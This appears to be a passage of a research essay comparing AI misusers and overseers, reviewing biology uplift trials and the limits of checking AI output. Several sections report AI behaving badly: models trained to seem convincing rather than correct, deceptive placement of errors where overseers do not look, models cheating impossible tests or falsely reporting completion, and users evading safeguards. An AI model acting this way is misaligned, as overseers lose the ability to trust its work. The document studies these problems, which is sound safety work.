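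Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in a body of work and reviewers notice 80 of them. If this kind of selection then removes nine in ten of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 8 noticeable errors and 20 hidden ones remain. Reviewers now catch only 8 of the 28 errors and miss the same 20 as before. If r was 0.80 at the start, it rises to 0.944, while c falls from 0.8 to about 0.29. On the twenty-step task, the overseer's chance of a sound result stays at 44%, while the chance for a user who checks nothing rises from 1% to 32%.

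On these assumptions, the same training helps the novice a great deal but does not help the overseer. A misuser gains when training removes errors that any reviewer could have caught, but the overseer was already catching those, so the claim that misusers and overseers share one limit fails here. This also means that an overseer cannot use past success at catching errors to estimate how many remain.

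Training can also make errors more convincing without making them rarer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small AI models to answer school mathematics problems in ways that an AI judge without an answer key would accept. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% of the answers were right throughout. A panel of judges from three model families, which had to agree unanimously, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that human judges' approval similarly rose without a rise in correctness.

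Zhou deliberately kept the models from reasoning step by step, which lowered their accuracy. When the models could reason and were right around 80% of the time, approval exceeded accuracy by only about 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it must be small for a very reliable AI. Misusers also encounter convincing errors, because the AIs they use are trained in a similar way, and a novice is probably easier to convince than the people who rated the AI's answers.

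When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. The judge's ability to solve the problem limits this method. It suits a checker who could do the work but has been reading passively, and does little for a novice or for someone overseeing an AI that is far better at the task.

### Experts, time and money

An overseer can openly ask experts for help, while a misuser who does so risks exposure. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which one person and an AI decide independently, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice settles any disagreement. This beat giving people the AI's advice directly in all ten datasets, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the gain was larger when the second person was good at the task. With experts' help, an overseer can therefore check work much better than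 their own knowledge would allow, but they lose this advantage over a misuser when no human can judge the work.

More reports from the same AI are a poor substitute for more experts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes ten hypothetical papers that each give evidence that the next AI is safe. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but if all ten rest on the same unexamined assumption, one mistake can invalidate them all. A reviewer who finds no fault in any single paper may never notice the shared assumption.

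Overseers have better access to experts than misusers do, but they also have much more work to check. A misuser may have a single plan and months to study it. An overseer who must approve 10,000 outputs in a forty-hour week has about 14 seconds for each. The overseer can estimate how common errors are by examining a random sample in depth, but this is a poor way to find rare ones. If one output in a thousand contains a hidden fatal error, a sample of a hundred has less than a 10% chance of including one. Fatigue makes this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that tired overseers may approve plans because the explanations are fluent, and that training on such approvals can reinforce the problem.

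Catalini and colleagues give a formula for the cost of checking. The cost rises with the checker's wage and with the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a new company. It falls with the checker's experience. But experienced people earn more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, hiring better checkers makes each check more expensive. Misusers face a different kind of obstacle, because months of study cost little money but may not provide the experience needed to make that study useful.

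### Feedback and second chances

In most research, people eventually discover errors that reviewers missed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon the idea. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* uses this example to explain why AI safety research is in a worse position. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they rely on indirect tests. If they wrongly conclude that it is safe, they may learn of the mistake only after releasing the AI.

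A misuser, like an overseer, may discover only at the end that a plan has failed, and may not be able to tell which step was at fault, so neither can replace judgement with trial and error. A misuser who fails may be able to try again, unless the failure has used up scarce materials or attracted the police. But an overseer who wrongly approves a dangerous AI may have no second chance. In everyday work such as programming, both usually get feedback early, so being unable to check the AI's work limits them less.

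### An AI that may be misleading its user

Deception changes the step model more than any other difference, because errors no longer fall at random. Suppose an overseer can check nineteen of twenty steps perfectly and the last one not at all. With an honest AI and r = 0.95, the work is sound 95% of the time. A deceptive AI that can predict which step the overseer won't check can put its one error there every time. The overseer checks the same share of steps in both cases, but against deception the result depends on the least-checked step rather than the average.

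Like an overseer, a misuser may face an AI that withholds its best help, since developers train models not to assist with serious harm. A novice could not easily tell a deliberately weak answer from an honest mistake. Despite their differences, misusers and overseers are both limited by their ability to check the AI's work, and deception makes that limit matter more.

Evidence from early 2026 shows that AI models behaved misleadingly, but does not show that they planned to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks, though its argument does not depend on deliberate sabotage. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. The Redwood Research post attributes such behaviour mainly to training that rewards apparent success. Its author gives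 a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year, but expects it to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

The same post describes a check that requires no expertise, which is to ask the AI whether it followed all its instructions. When the author did this, AIs that had skipped parts of a task typically admitted it at once. AI reviewers were less reliable, and persuasive write-ups occasionally fooled them even when their instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for.

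## Trials of novices on written biology tasks

Written biology questions are a good test of how much novices gain from answers they can hardly check, because the experimenters know the right answers and nobody needs a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues published the main study of this kind in February 2026. Most of them worked at Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers, or at SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

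The 57 participants reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from outside the sciences with degrees in subjects such as English, film and sociology, answered written questions over two months, each alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a background in science, engineering or mathematics and could program. Most of them did a single long coding task and were randomly assigned to do it with or without AI.

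The study used eight sets of tasks. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest assignment. People in the AI condition could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could compare the models' answers. People in the other condition had web search with AI summaries turned off. Every half hour, participants wrote down their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

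### How much the novices gained

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After statistical adjustment, novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 1 to 4.6, or an accuracy of roughly 18%, close to the "over 17%" in the study. So novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often. The gain was real, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which means an accuracy between about 12% and 27% for someone who starts at 5%.

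Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test their score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, and on a similar test about human pathogens it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. The table compares novices with AI to experts without it and to models working alone. The model's score in the first row comes from *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test.

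| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (leading model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best model) |

The novices beat the experts on two of these three tests. Part of their advantage may have been time, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30.

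All the scores look low partly because the marking is strict. Each question in these three tests lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if the person picks every true statement and no false one. Suppose a question has six statements and people judge each one independently. A score of 5.1% then means judging about 61% of single statements correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A score of 27.7% means about 81%, the experts' 22.2% means about 78%, and the leading model's 43.8% means about 87%. The novices with AI therefore judged single statements much more accurately than their scores suggest, but one wrong judgement still made the whole answer wrong, just as one wrong step makes a plan fail.

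The exception among the eight sets was a long virology assignment, on which novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone on this assignment received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to add because novices could read the paper instead of searching for information. If they are right, much of the gain on the other tasks came from help with finding relevant information.

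The largest gain, from 16.7% to 77.8%, came on one of the coding tasks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists four automatic checks that determine whether an answer to this task is correct. Participants who could program might have written similar checks. If they did, the result fits the prediction that novices gain most where mistakes are easy to detect.

### Why novices scored below the models

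On the molecular biology test, the best model available to the novices was right 49.2% of the time, while the novices were right 25.3% of the time. They would have nearly doubled their score if they had pasted each question into that model and copied out its answer.

A small amount of interference can cause a loss of this size. If a novice starts with six correct judgements and has a one-in-ten chance of changing each one to a wrong answer, all six stay correct only 53% of the time. That would lower a score of 49.2% to about 26%.

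But the novices could have lost those answers in other ways. They did not know which model was best, and they spread their questions over many. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular, received only a third of all messages. It may be fairer to compare the novices with the average model, which they matched almost exactly on the pathogen test. They may also have asked about a question piece by piece, or left out details that the models needed, which would be a failure of elicitation. Choosing between models that disagree, however, is a form of checking, since it means deciding which answer is right.

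Zhang and colleagues suspect that elicitation and reliance were both problems. Their platform recorded the conversations, so it would be possible to count how often a model gave the right answer and the novice then submitted a wrong one. But their analysis of behaviour is based mainly on participants' notes, which cannot establish whether both were problems.

Novices scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, while the best model alone scored 21.1% and the average model 10.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. The evidence for this is slight. The study used only 18 questions from the exam, so 27.8% corresponds to five right answers and 21.1% to about four. A few participants also found exam questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on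 this set early.

### How the novices checked, and how sure they were

In their notes, 83.1% of the novices with AI mentioned at least one attempt to verify a model's output, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which model's answer to believe. An AI system classified the notes, and a single mention was enough to count, so the figures don't measure how often the novices checked or whether checking worked.

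The notes that Zhang and colleagues reproduce show several ways of checking. One participant saw Claude and Gemini disagree about whether a laboratory step would do damage, and used outside sources to settle it. Another checked every number against the original database. A third didn't feel stuck because the models mostly gave similar answers, which is reassuring only if the models don't make the same errors. A fourth, working on the pathogen questions, got past difficulties by "either relying on the model or just moving on".

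It is plausible that the models also supplied some of the checking ability the novices lacked, but Zhang and colleagues provide only weak evidence for this. They estimate that access to AI raised by 37 percentage points the share of responses in which people reported correcting a major error, and they suggest that these corrections account for the gains better than explanations or information do. But the confidence interval runs from about 6 to 67 points, and only 16.9% of participants with AI mentioned even one such correction.

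Calibration is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. When well-calibrated people are 70% sure of their answers, about 70% of those answers are right. Novices were badly overconfident with or without AI. When they were 100% sure, those with AI scored about 45% on average and those without it about 35%.

AI therefore made a confident answer more likely to be right, but it also made people confident much more often. Most confidence ratings given with AI were close to the maximum, while those given without it were spread over the whole scale. Suppose novices are fully confident in 20 answers out of 100 without AI and in 50 with it (these counts are invented). About 13 of the confident answers would be wrong without AI, and 27 or 28 with it. A novice acting alone on confident answers would have more right ones to use with AI, but also more wrong ones that they saw no reason to check.

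### Gains without expertise

These results count against a strong form of the claim that people who can't check AI output gain little from it. People with no training in biology got more than three times as many answers right, and sometimes beat experts. Participants who deferred more also scored higher, which is further evidence against the claim, but this is only a correlation. People may defer most on questions where all the models agree, and those questions may be easier.

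The study supports a weaker form of the claim. The novices left many right answers unused, and their confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong. Better judgement would have helped with both. But on the molecular biology test, copying the best model's answers would have recovered most of what they lost, and copying takes no expertise once someone has told them which model is best.

Central to the claim is whether people who can check AI output gain more from the same models than people who cannot. The study cannot show this because its experts worked without AI.

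Refusals were probably not what held the novices back, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. (Zhang and colleagues add that plausible wrong answers might deter a misuser more than refusals do.)

The study has other limits. The results on the written questions come from ten people, and most questions were attempted by only two. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort and confidence. They earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to check their answers thoroughly. One participant without AI mentioned past laboratory work, so the novices may not all have been complete beginners.

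The format of the questions matters more. A multiple-choice test supplies the possible answers, and one participant without AI found it much easier to eliminate wrong statements than to look for the right one. Someone planning a real project has to think of the steps before judging them, and can't be sure a right one is among them.

### When novices write whole plans

Other researchers have asked people to write a complete plan for a hypothetical biological attack, and had experts grade it. Nobody carries the plans out. Writing a plan is closer to what a misuser would have to do than answering a test question, and a plan has many more places for a mistake that would make it fail.

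*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared plans for a biological attack written by twelve three-person teams. Some teams had only internet access, and others also had one of two chatbots from 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. On a nine-point scale of viability, the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the teams were meant to include someone with experience in biology, so the comparison provides little evidence about novices.

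The teams' remarks are more informative about checking. One of the chatbots refused so many questions that its users went back to web search. The other refused fewer, but its users did slightly worse. Mouton and colleagues suggest that the teams may have accepted inaccurate answers without checking them, or that checking may have used up the time the chatbot saved. One team thought that with verification added, the chatbot "may be a net neutral". Another team was pleased with the information it got, but its plan scored lowest of the twelve.

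RAND also had three extra teams whose members lacked relevant training. Two of the teams knew little about either biology or chatbots, and they wrote the worst and third-worst of all fifteen plans. The other team knew chatbots well but had no background in biology, and its plan received the highest score. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the chatbot. The plan was also scored without a final round of discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Still, the result suggests that some people without training can learn much of what they need within weeks, so their ability to check AI output is not fixed.

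Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating RAND's findings as conclusive. A trial reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which pairs of people wrote plans in six hours, also found no significant gain from Meta's model.

Trials of newer models produced a different result. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude. Anthropic had removed the model's safeguards, so refusals could not hide its abilities. People who used Claude 4 models scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

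The drop in critical failures matters because these are the errors an unskilled user most needs to catch. It does not show that the participants caught them, since a model that makes fewer fatal mistakes leads to better plans even if the user checks nothing.

A much larger trial found no such gain in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model, before its release, helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The 139 participants in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. One group had only web search, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan with web search on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The experts who graded the plans did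 not know which ones involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. Their demanding standard required a gain that was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale on the same measure, both for plans written with the model and for plans revised with it.

For the revised plans, participants brought the model a finished plan with faults they had not noticed or could not fix. A model that reliably found those faults would have made up for the novices' inability to check their plans. In chemistry, revising with the model somewhat improved the practical side of the plans, but Gupta and colleagues report no comparable gain in biology.

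The novices may have judged poorly, but the model's instruction may also not have been good enough. Experts rated it as equal to an expert's in only 19% of the biology cases. Good instruction was not sufficient for material uplift, however. The model reached expert level in 69% of the chemistry cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

The most recent trial, in the Beam report of November 2026, used models that far outscore experts on the written tests. On the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 50.5%, while experts scored 21.1%. Reflection AI gave each model to ten people who had no scientific education and no more than an undergraduate degree. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and an expert marked the plans on 14 points.

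Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The models' knowledge did not carry over into most of the plans, but the trial cannot show why. Participants could use only their assigned model, so they had no independent source to check it against. They may also have asked poor questions or run out of time. Refusals may have contributed too, at least for Beam, which refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test, compared with at most 35.9% for Kimi K3.

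Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no group with internet access only, so it did not measure uplift directly, although people who scored zero with a model did not gain much from it. The average scores were 6.6 for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam. Most of the difference comes from one person, who scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. One success among ten people is compatible with a true success rate from less than 1% to about 45%. For misuse, that rate matters more than the typical score of zero, because one capable user may be enough to cause harm.

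## Trials of novices in the laboratory

A written plan can look right and still fail in practice, so Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which novices did practical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues, who report the results, describe it as the largest and longest trial of its kind. The tasks represented the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, but participants worked with low-risk materials, and the tasks were not linked into a real project.

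None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

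The participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. For each of five tasks they received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work without asking anybody for help. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

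The trial had five tasks. Success meant completing the three core ones: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were pipetting accurately and measuring a quantity of RNA.

### How many people succeeded

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other would have reversed the order. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives these success rates:

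| Task | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of those without AI (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a lead this large about 6% of the time. Hong and colleagues tested only whether AI helped, not whether it might do harm, and didn't adjust for testing several tasks, so the evidence is weaker than the P value suggests. Still, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly larger, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

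After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true figure under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might more than double it.

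The AI group also got further through the tasks, leading on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people pass from one step to the next and an early lead carries over. A separate analysis estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task.

Low statistical power is enough to explain why the result was not significant. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one.

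Most forecasters had expected more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The virologists' main mistake was to greatly overestimate how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected AI to raise success by only a third, which was close to the trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks.

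### Unworkable choices in the cloning task

Molecular cloning is the most useful task for studying checking, because part of it needs no practical skill. Participants had to work out at a computer which of the available DNA pieces would fit together into the required product. This was the only task on which the AI group did worse. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that AI would help more here than on the other core tasks, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%.

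Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. AI users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they requested the correct materials at a similar rate. We would expect this if they acted on answers they could not check.

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They found that the original analysis had overcounted correct requests. It counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as correct, but many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method to join the right pieces. More than half therefore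 made a last attempt that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out.

Some novices had weeks to discover a mistake. Anyone who made a product could get a test result within a day, but a bad result does not show whether the plan or the practical work was at fault.

By a rough calculation, a reliable check might have doubled the AI group's success rate. Of the 29 people with a workable combination and method, 12 (41%) succeeded. If the other 31 had been warned in time, found a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more people would have completed the task, raising the group's success rate from 16% to 32%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who learned that their plan was wrong would still have had to find a better one, and those who chose badly may also have been worse at the practical work.

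Nobody directly measured how often participants recognised a model's error. Some of the 31 may have misread a correct answer or made the choice themselves. Others may have suspected a mistake but had no better idea. The notebooks show that unworkable plans went uncorrected, but not that participants believed the plans would work.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute more of the failures to the models. They report that mid-2025 models performed much worse on poorly written questions than 2026 models do, and made several serious mistakes that the newer ones do not. A single failure can therefore have several causes, and correcting any one of them might have prevented it. A newer model or a better question might have produced a right answer, and a user who recognised the error could have asked again.

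The participants did learn something about the models' limits. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users were probably disappointed with the models and not just with the difficulty of the work. Hong and colleagues consider this consistent with their suggestion that novices may not recognise wrong or incomplete answers, since people can learn over several weeks that a source is disappointing without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. But they would also lose faith in a model that was accurate but of little use for practical work.

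### Results that fit the claim badly

If checking were the main limit, participants who knew more biology should have gained more from AI. Hong and colleagues could test this only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The benefit of AI in cell culture did not clearly depend on prior experience.

The prediction failed, but not severely. The trial excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so it compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners. Participants had also managed to get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, so there may have been fewer errors for a knowledgeable person to catch.

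People who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture either (estimated odds ratio 1.39, confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Novices who cannot tell good advice from bad may not be able to make up for it by questioning a model repeatedly or comparing several models. However, people also ask more questions when they are stuck, which could hide a real benefit of heavier use.

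### Poor questions and practical skill

The main evidence for weak elicitation is that 40% of the AI group apparently never uploaded an image, though they could have photographed their cells or an unfamiliar machine and asked for help. The true share may be lower, because the count leaves out images sent to Claude, which the researchers could not export. Uploading more images did not predict success at cell culture. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the older models handled poor questions badly, which is better evidence that elicitation mattered.

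A lack of tacit knowledge plausibly explains many of the failures. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text at teaching people to keep cells free of contamination or to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. In the cloning task, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Poor technique probably accounts for some of those failures, though participants may also have received bad advice at later steps or run out of time.

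AI users did noticeably better at cell culture, which experts associate with skills learned from a mentor, but no better at cloning, which began with a problem they could solve on a screen. If practical skill had been the only obstacle, AI should have helped least with the most hands-on work and most with work at a computer. The results are consistent with users having difficulty checking answers, but also with the models being unreliable, because the models gave their worst advice on cloning.

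Even without AI, 55% of novices succeeded at cell culture. This should not have greatly surprised Hong and colleagues, whose planning figure was 53%, but they call it much higher than they anticipated and say it challenges the assumption that the task depends on tacit skill.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and co-authors, 2026) argues that people who work on biosecurity may be relying too heavily on lack of laboratory experience as a protection. Drawing on some 60 years of combined experience, it says that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial gives this view limited support. Some novices learned basic skills within weeks, but about 94% did not complete the three core tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials provided.

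### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. All ten had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, and those who failed could try once more.

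On the first attempt, three of the five AI users completed all the steps, compared with one of the five people working without AI. If AI made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, four AI users and three of the others had completed all the steps. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three of the AI users and two of the others.

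In each group, then, one person passed every daily check but did not have a confirmed product. The main daily sign of success was bacterial growth, which is easy to see but does not show that the bacteria have made the right protein. A novice without access to the final test would have had good reason to think the work had succeeded.

The pilot cannot show how well novices cope on their own, because an expert helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by improving their question for the AI. The expert therefore supplied some of the prompting skill, and perhaps some of the judgement, that an unaided novice would lack.

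While designing the pilot, the researchers tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Noticing this error takes no training, but it still caused substantial confusion, because a novice who knows that an instruction is wrong may not know what to do instead. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that one confidently wrong instruction can waste hours and encourage unsafe improvisation. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but participants then complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down. Long answers are also harder to check.

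Future trials could test error detection more directly. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at every stage, and letting people attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. They also suggest introducing faults, such as mislabelled samples, that are hard to diagnose without AI. Researchers could also plant errors in the AI's advice.

### Trials with newer models or trained people

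No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. Reflection AI wrote in November 2026 that its laboratory trials for more capable models were at an early stage. Active Site plans to repeat its trial and thinks the method could be extended to people with more training, such as PhD students.

There is also little evidence on trained people in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues mention that junior researchers carried out successful gene-editing experiments using CRISPR-GPT, an AI system built for that work. This shows that people with some training can put AI advice into practice, but not how much it helped them.

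Trials are scarce more because it is hard to find people able to run them than because of money. One of the Active Site trial's authors, in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on one leading set of written biology questions. The trial took the full attention of a team of four for more than a year, during which AI companies launched four new leading models. The author would like to see trials about every six months. Even the researchers have trouble checking what the models told people, because it is still difficult to search hundreds of pages of conversation for wrong advice.

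The same post warns that a trial like this may underestimate how much AI can help a determined person, who could spend months learning to use it well. The trial was also easier than real misuse in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials.

Rodriguez and colleagues think that studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift, but the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues were less optimistic about a repeat of the trial. After learning the 2025 results, their median forecast was that only 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. A large gain from newer models among equally inexperienced people would suggest that the unreliability of the 2025 models had been a major limit.

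## Trials and expert reviews with trained biologists

Studies that include trained biologists can better test whether people who know more biology gain more from AI. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early comparison of 50 experts, who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. Everyone answered written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used AI.

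On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised their average completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41. The experts' larger gains fit the prediction, but chance could easily have produced them. With about 25 people in each condition, the study could detect only very large effects, and no difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons. The difference between the experts' and students' gains is even less certain than the gains themselves, because it combines the uncertainty in both.

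The experts also used a different model, a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and students spent time trying to get around the safeguards. In a small sample of conversations, the experts asked more detailed questions. Either difference could explain the experts' larger gain even if they never caught an error. OpenAI declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, partly because the students were more educated and experienced than it had expected. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 reached the experts' baseline.

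### How many errors trained people removed

Two years later, Anthropic tested whether stronger models could help trained people write a plan without a fatal error. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model that April, describes the trial. Biologists with PhDs but no background in biological weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure, and graders checked each plan for 18 possible critical failures. The table also includes an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5.

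| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than six others who had only the internet. But every plan had critical failures, and the best plans had two.

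The biologists' plans had slightly more critical failures than the plans the model wrote alone, whereas they should have had fewer if the biologists had been good at removing the model's errors. The groups are small, so the true difference could go either way. If the number of failures had a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.8 fewer failures with a biologist to 1.4 more. That would rule out the biologists having cut the model's failures by half, but not by a fifth.

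The biologists also did not start from a finished plan by the model, so they may have removed some of its errors and added their own. The model had extra tools when it worked alone. Both differences weaken the comparison. Researchers could learn more by giving biologists the model's finished plans and counting the failures they repair.

Better checking would have helped a lot here. If 4.3 failures out of 18 were spread evenly and independently, a plan would have less than a 1% chance of having none. Someone who could fix four in five would raise that chance to about 41%. These biologists had far more training than the novices in earlier trials, but apparently not enough in the right specialty to do this.

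The model's reliability mattered too. Users with similar training averaged 6.6 failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Some of this drop may be chance, since people using the older Opus 4.5 did better than those using Opus 4.6, although the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours and the later groups had three.

### Help where the user knows least

More than a dozen specialists also red-teamed Mythos Preview, testing it for dangerous abilities. They rated its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

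Several of these specialists independently concluded that the model helped users most with subjects they knew least about. One warned that it might have seemed that way partly because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field.

Suppose one in five of the model's answers is wrong in every field, and a virologist notices four in five of the wrong answers about viruses but only one in five of those about chemistry. To the virologist, the model will seem to be right 84% of the time on viruses and 96% on chemistry, although its accuracy is 80% on both. A chemist could test the virologist's impression by marking the same chemistry answers, but Anthropic does not report such a test.

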